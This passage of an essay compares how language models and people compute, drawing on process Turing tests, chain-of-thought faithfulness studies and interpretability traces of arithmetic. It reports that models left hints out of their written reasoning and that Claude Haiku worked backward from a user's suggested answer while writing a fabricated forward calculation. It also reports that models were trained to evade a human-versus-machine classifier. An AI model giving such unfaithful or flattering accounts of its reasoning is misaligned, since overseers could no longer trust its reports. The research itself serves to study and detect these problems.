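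The argument is right that Centaur receives written descriptions of experiments instead of taking part in them. It can predict only what someone has put into words, which excludes much of seeing and moving. But the demon's description of the algorithm is too coarse. A computer fetches and carries out one instruction after another whether it is running a chess program or a spreadsheet, even though chess and accounting are different tasks. In Pylyshyn's terms, producing one token after another may belong to Centaur's architecture, and the trained network may run quite different algorithms on that architecture for gambling and for memory tests. Whether it does is an empirical question that the thought experiment cannot answer.

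*Not Even Wrong* (2025), an earlier comment, described Centaur as a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". It noted that the first version of the Centaur paper claimed a unified model of human cognition and that the published version was more cautious. The published paper calls such a model a first step towards a unified theory, and its authors hope to use the model to develop better psychological theories. A good predictor can help with this even if it works quite differently from a person, because it shows how much of the variation in choices a theory could explain.

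### The Process Turing Test

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) looked at patterns of behaviour within a task as well as the final score. They gave 30 short tasks, most of them from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and to agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents saw screenshots of the same web pages as the people and replied with actions such as clicks. Each agent completed the set 50 times.

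On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from the people's. The researchers then trained a classifier for each task to tell people from agents, using either the score or what they call process features. For example, in a gambling task with four decks of cards, these features include how often a player stays with a deck after winning and leaves it after losing. In a memory task, they include whether mistakes occur at the beginning, middle or end of a list.

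The measure of the classifier's success is its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent. Guessing gives 0.5. On the 13 matched tasks, the average AUC was 0.55 when the classifier used scores and 0.88 when it used process features. Two players can thus get similar scores in a game while playing it in recognisably different ways.

These features are still behaviour, so researchers have to infer the process from them. Some of the differences may also come from how the agents used the web pages. A person moves a mouse across a grid of pictures, while an agent looks at a still image and returns coordinates, so the order of their clicks could differ even if they recognised the pictures in the same way. The tasks had at most ten trials each, which makes differences in score harder to detect. Three of the four researchers work for a company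 called Proof of Human, which presumably has an interest in tests that separate people from machines.

They also examined whether training could remove the difference, using three tasks that work as text: the gambling task, a card-sorting task with a hidden rule that changes, and a task in which players pay to uncover information before deciding. They trained models of several sizes in two ways. Action training taught a model to predict each human choice in a task, as Centaur's training had done for many tasks at once. Process training added a penalty for unusual process features,

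λ Σ wₖ ((fₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²,

where fₖ is the model's value for feature k, μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation among people, and λ and wₖ set how much the penalty and each feature count. Suppose that people repeat their previous choice 40 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a model repeats it 80 per cent of the time. The model is two standard deviations away, so this feature contributes 4 to the sum before weighting.

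| Model | Average distance from people, in standard deviations | Runs that the classifier took for human |
|---|---|---|
| The three agents without extra training | 1.07 to 1.65 | at most 20% |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% |
| Action training, same task | 0.40 | 42% |
| Process training, same task | 0.22 | 66% |
| Action training, different task | 0.62 | 17% |
| Process training, different task | 0.66 | 20% |

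After process training, the largest model passed as human in 90.5 per cent of its runs when classified by the features the training targeted. When the researchers left some features out of the training and classified the models by those alone, process-trained models passed in 39 per cent of runs on average, compared with 34 per cent after action training and 43 per cent for Centaur. On a different task, the average for process-trained models fell to 20 per cent, only slightly above that for action-trained models.

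A model that had learned to decide the way people do should also have become more human on measures it wasn't trained on. The process-trained models did so only slightly within a task and hardly at all between tasks, so they had probably just learned to produce the statistics in the penalty. The same could happen with response times. If developers trained a model to write more tokens where people take longer, its token counts could match human times on the training problems even if nothing else about its method had changed. Researchers would need problems or measures outside the training to tell whether anything had.

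## Looking for the algorithm inside the model

Many different methods can produce the same token counts or the same errors. Pylyshyn considered intermediate states more direct evidence of a method. Psychologists mostly get this evidence from what people say. With a language model, researchers can read any chain of thought it writes before it answers. If they have a copy of the network, they can also read the numbers that pass between its layers and change some of them to see whether the answer changes.

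### Whether the chain records the computation

Richardson and colleagues define faithfulness as the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects the computation that produced its answer. This reasoning can be correct without being faithful. For example, a pupil might copy 95 from her neighbour and then write out a correct column addition that she didn't use to get the answer.

*Reasoning for No Reason* describes a 2025 experiment on faithfulness by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If a model switched to C when given the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1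 in 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The summary also notes that a model given a hint does not need a chain, since it can repeat the suggested answer. The experiment may therefore underestimate how faithful chains are on problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving something out is different from misreporting it. A network's computation is spread over many units that work at once, so any account of it in sentences has to compress it. On questions that take several steps, many of the chains that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models. Models also mentioned the hint much more often when they were allowed to reason at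 greater length.

A larger budget can raise this figure without making any single chain more complete. Suppose that one chain in five mentions the hint. If a model writes ten independent chains, the probability that at least one of them mentions it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

So the model is able to report the hint, but most of its chains still omit it.

A hint can also influence a model's answer through a chain of thought that never mentions the hint. A model given a hint for C might write arguments for C, which might then lead it to answer C. These arguments would help cause the answer, but the chain would omit the hint that prompted them.

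The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* objects that tests of this kind assume the answer depends on the chain alone. If two chains are nearly the same but the answers differ, something besides the chain must have affected the answer. The post argues that there is no reason to expect a chain to include everything that affected the answer, since people's explanations of themselves don't either. This is a good defence of chains as explanations, but a test of strong equivalence needs a complete chain, because a list of steps that omits something the answer depended on is not the whole algorithm.

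### Comparing a chain with the network

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers also compared the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary language model, with its internal activity. A single unit in a network is often hard to interpret because it responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, made of features that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as numbers ending in 6. The researchers traced which features influenced which others, then checked the results by suppressing features in the original network.

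One problem required the square root of 0.64. The trace showed that Haiku did use the square root of 64, as it had written in its chain of thought. Another problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku couldn't calculate this cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the trace showed that it had got this figure by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku changed its chain of thought to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, it got 8 for the root of 64 whatever the user suggested.

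Reading the two chains would not have revealed this difference, since both are written as forward calculations. The researchers chose the problems because they already suspected what they would find, so the examples don't show how often models work backwards.

### Performative scaffolding

In a letter about the token-time match, Yueqing Hu used the phrase "performative scaffolding" for text that shapes what a model writes next without faithfully representing its computation.

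In a 2025 experiment, Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained networks to find paths through mazes, using examples in which a record of a search came before each solution. For some networks, they replaced the records with ones that had nothing to do with the maze. These networks did about as well as those trained on the right records. The extra tokens may have helped by giving the networks more opportunity to compute, whatever they appeared to describe. In 2026, Stechly's research group, led by Subbarao Kambhampati, presented a position paper titled *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces*.

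Small networks trained only on mazes may be a poor guide to large reasoning models. A reasoning chain can also influence an answer without faithfully describing how the model reached it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning traces influence models' answers but that models do not acknowledge the influence. This is compatible with the chain being scaffolding, because scaffolding also has to affect what comes next.

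Hu and Wang argue that if chains were pure scaffolding, their length should be only loosely related to a problem's structure, or should follow coarse cues such as the length of the question. They found that chain length also followed finer differences, including whether a sum in digits needs a carry. They accept that this does not settle whether the chains are faithful. Useful scaffolding might also be longer for harder problems.

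De Varda and colleagues replied to Hu by comparing chains with people's verbal reports. Jessica (2026), in *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, describes a more general version of this reply, which holds that people can't fully report their own reasoning, beliefs or intentions, so it would be unfair to demand complete faithfulness from a model before applying those words to it.

Chains of thought read like people's verbal reports, but that doesn't make them better evidence about algorithms. Verbal reports are unreliable, so psychologists check them against response times and errors. They also prefer reports that people give as they work, as in *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations*, a study of experts and novices. A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud, since the model writes it before the answer, while an explanation written afterward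 is more like a report from memory.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers have compared a model's explanation of how it adds with the method it used. They asked Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced how it arrived at 95 without writing any steps. They found several paths that worked in parallel.

1. Early features respond to properties of the two numbers. Some respond to a number that ends in 6 or 9, others to a number of roughly the right size.
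2. On the last-digit path, a feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It works like an entry in an addition table, and leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.
3. On the approximate path, a feature responds to adding something near 36 to something near 60. It leads to a feature for sums near 92.
4. Later features combine "near 92" with "ends in 5" to give 95. A further path of intermediate precision also contributes.

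The researchers then interfered with the paths separately. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path failed but the approximate path was mostly unaffected, and Haiku answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 plus 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, although 6 plus 6 would have given 92. So the last-digit path helps determine the answer, but the simple description of it only roughly predicts what happens when part of it is missing.

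The entries of the addition table are there because of what a single feature can do. A feature adds up a contribution from each number and responds if the total is above zero. Let f(x, y) be the total for x + y before this cut-off. As each number contributes separately,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

A feature that detected sums of 5 would need its total to be positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Added together, those two totals equal the combined totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of these would also be positive and the feature would respond to that pair too. No feature can therefore detect exactly the pairs that add up to 5 directly from the two numbers. The network has to detect particular combinations first and then combine the results.

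Haiku also answered 95 when asked to reply in one word. Asked how it had got there, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The trace showed no such procedure. Haiku presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add because training strengthened whatever produced the right number. It gave this explanation after answering, though, and a model that writes out the carry before answering may really use it.

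### Rotating dials and a bag of heuristics

In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed that three medium-sized language models add by rotation. They found that the models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, with positions repeating every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The circle for 10 works like a dial marked 0 to 9, so 36 and 86 have the same position. Under this proposal, the models add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle.

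| Dial | 36 | 59 | Total angle | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats after 10, 36° per unit | 216° | 324° | 540°, which is the same as 180° | 5 |
| Repeats after 100, 3.6° per unit | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The network doesn't store the angles themselves but their sines and cosines, which it can combine by the rule

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a similar one for the sine. The dial that repeats after 100 would be enough for this sum if the network could read it exactly. But an error of 10 degrees shifts its reading by almost 3, whereas on the dial that repeats after 10 the same error is less than a third of a digit. Reading the tens from one dial and the last digit from the other would be more reliable, much as Haiku combines an estimate with a last digit.

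In the second account, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models solve arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics". Individual units respond to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers lying in a certain range, and each raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern. No single unit solves the problem, but together they raise the probability of the right answer the most. For example, if one unit responds to sums from 90 to 99, another to odd sums and a third to sums divisible by 5, only 95 fits all three patterns.

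The three accounts are closer than they first appear. Anthropic's researchers think their results broadly agree with the bag of heuristics, and they see their features as more and less precise versions of the dials. But they also found features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9, which are hard to describe as rotations. Either the dials are only part of the mechanism, or these features partly result from how the researchers divided the mechanism into features.

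### School methods and human short cuts

None of these methods includes a carry. Haiku gets the tens digit from its estimate, so the last-digit path never has to pass a 1 to the next column. The lack of a carry should affect the mistakes a system makes. In a simplified model of Haiku's method, it picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate. An estimate of 92 gives 95, but 89 gives 85 and 101 gives 105.

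| Method | What it works out on the way to 95 | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | 6 + 9 = 15, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | 85, from forgetting the carry |
| Rounding | 36 + 60 = 96, then 96 − 1 | 97, from adding the 1 |
| Splitting | 30 + 50 = 80 and 6 + 9 = 15 | 85, from adding only 5 of the 15 |
| Estimate and last digit | Near 92, ends in 5 | 85 or 105, from a poor estimate |

Forgetting a carry always makes the answer too small, and it can happen only when there is something to carry. A poor estimate can make the answer 10 too large or 10 too small, and it can just as easily affect a problem with no carry, such as 31 + 42. A large sample of errors could therefore distinguish the methods, even though both can produce the wrong answer 85.

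Haiku's method differs from column addition, but people often don't use it either. An adult who works out 36 + 59 in her head may well round 59 up to 60, and may use another method for the next sum. A mismatch with the school method therefore doesn't show that a model adds in a way no person does.

People also use a sum's rough size and the pattern of its last digit, at least when they check answers. The psychologists Mark Ashcraft and John Battaglia found in 1978 that people reject a wrong sum faster if it is far from the right one. In 1984 Krueger and Hallford found that people also reject it faster if it is odd when it should be even. Someone shown 36 + 59 = 94 may notice, before working out the sum, that an even number plus an odd one can't be even. These experiments tested checking, not calculating, so they don't show that people add as Haiku does, but they make its combination of clues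 seem less alien than it does when compared with column addition.

### Whether a network has an algorithmic level

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin and colleagues, uses "algorithm" to mean a general method that works for any numbers. In the wider sense of a procedure that leads from input to output, a bag of heuristics is also an algorithm, though it may fail for numbers much larger than those in the training data. We can therefore ask whether it is strongly equivalent to the procedure a person uses.

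A more basic doubt is whether a trained network has any one algorithm to discover. Ku and colleagues note that neural networks blur the line between Marr's algorithmic and hardware levels. The designers of a cash register chose its procedure and then built something to carry it out. Training adjusted Haiku's connections directly, without anyone choosing a procedure, so the procedure is a description that researchers arrive at afterwards. Ku and colleagues also report that some advocates of neural networks have argued that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation either.

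Ku and colleagues distinguish two kinds of research that can support such a description. The first maps what information a network contains and where, for example by finding that its activity varies with the last digit of a number. But the network may not use all the information it contains, so in the second kind, causal research, researchers change the activity and observe the effect. In activation patching, for example, they run the network on one problem, copy part of its activity into a run on another problem, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

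By this standard, Haiku has an algorithm for addition in an approximate sense. The two-path description predicts that interfering with one path should leave the other's contribution largely intact, and this is what happens. But Haiku gave 91 where one would expect 92, so the description omits something. The legible substitute also had an average error of about 22 per cent in reproducing the network's internal activity.

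Anderson's problem of mimicry also arises here. One researcher may describe part of a network as rotating dials and another as looking up digits in a table, and both descriptions may predict the same answers. Unlike psychologists, the researchers can change any number in the network, so they can decide between the descriptions by making a change for which the two predict different effects. If there is no such change, the descriptions are probably two ways of describing one algorithm.

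### Forward passes, written steps or both

Ku and colleagues mention that Newell and Anderson wanted to divide Marr's middle level into algorithms and the cognitive architecture that runs them. Pylyshyn's strong equivalence depends on this division, so anyone who applies it to a language model has to decide which of the model's operations are basic.

One option is to look inside the forward pass and count the operations that engineers built into the network, such as adding weighted numbers, applying a cut-off and fetching information from earlier tokens. The trained connections then contain the program. The advantage is that we know exactly what these operations are, while nobody knows what the mind's are. But this choice makes strong equivalence with people very unlikely. Even if Haiku wrote out a sum in columns, it would produce each digit through thousands of operations that probably have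 no counterparts in a pupil's mind. Richardson and colleagues seem to have this level in mind when they say that a brain and a transformer don't share an algorithm or an architecture.

Another option is to treat a whole forward pass as one basic operation, which takes the text so far and produces a token. The algorithm is then the sequence of written steps. Researchers who measure a model's work by counting tokens assume this, whether or not they say so. Pylyshyn's account gives the assumption some support. He allows a theorist to combine several operations into one if the amount of computation they use doesn't depend on the input, and every pass uses roughly the same amount.

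But he also regarded an intermediate state as the most direct evidence that an operation is not basic, and forward passes contain such states, including "near 92". When Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it wrote "Austin" and contributed to that answer, though there was also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. A theory that treats adding two-digit numbers, or finding a state and its capital, as one basic operation leaves out much of what it should explain, as does the chess model with "find the winning move" as a basic operation. Hu and Wang suggest that how deep in its layers the network does its work for each token may be a better measure of effort than the number of tokens.

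A third possibility includes both levels. Learned abilities such as adding two digits would count as basic operations, and the written text would serve as a workspace, like scratch paper. Some independent evidence suggests that such abilities are reusable parts. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Haiku predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

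Including both levels also helps explain why writing out the steps can make performance worse. Ku and colleagues describe tasks in which verbal reasoning harms both people and models, such as recognising faces or learning to classify strings of letters that follow an unstated grammar. A model probably has different methods available when it writes out steps than when it answers at once, because steps that only recorded what happens in a forward pass should make little difference to performance.

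The verdict on strong equivalence depends on the choice. The table compares Haiku with a pupil who adds column by column and has memorized single-digit sums.

| What counts as basic | Haiku answers 95 at once | Haiku writes out the columns and uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Operations inside the forward pass | Different algorithm | Different algorithm |
| A whole forward pass | One step, where the pupil takes several | Same algorithm, if its written steps match hers |
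| Learned abilities, with text as a workspace | Different algorithm, which combines an estimate with a last digit | Same algorithm, if adding two digits is basic for both |

Pylyshyn required independent evidence for an architecture, so by his standard we can't just choose the row that gives the answer we prefer. His test of cognitive penetrability provides a little such evidence. Haiku's figure of 0.8 for the cosine depended on the user's claim in a way that makes sense given its content. This suggests that the written calculation belongs to the program, not the architecture. It doesn't show whether adding 6 and 9 is a basic operation.

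Researchers can test whether a model uses the steps it writes by altering one of them. Suppose a model adding 36 and 59 writes that 6 + 9 is 15 and that it must carry 1, and someone changes the 1 to a 2 before it continues. If the model uses the carry, it should add 3, 5 and 2 and get 105. If it still answers 95, it may have noticed and corrected the mistake, or reached the answer in another way. Tracing its internal activity could help distinguish these cases.
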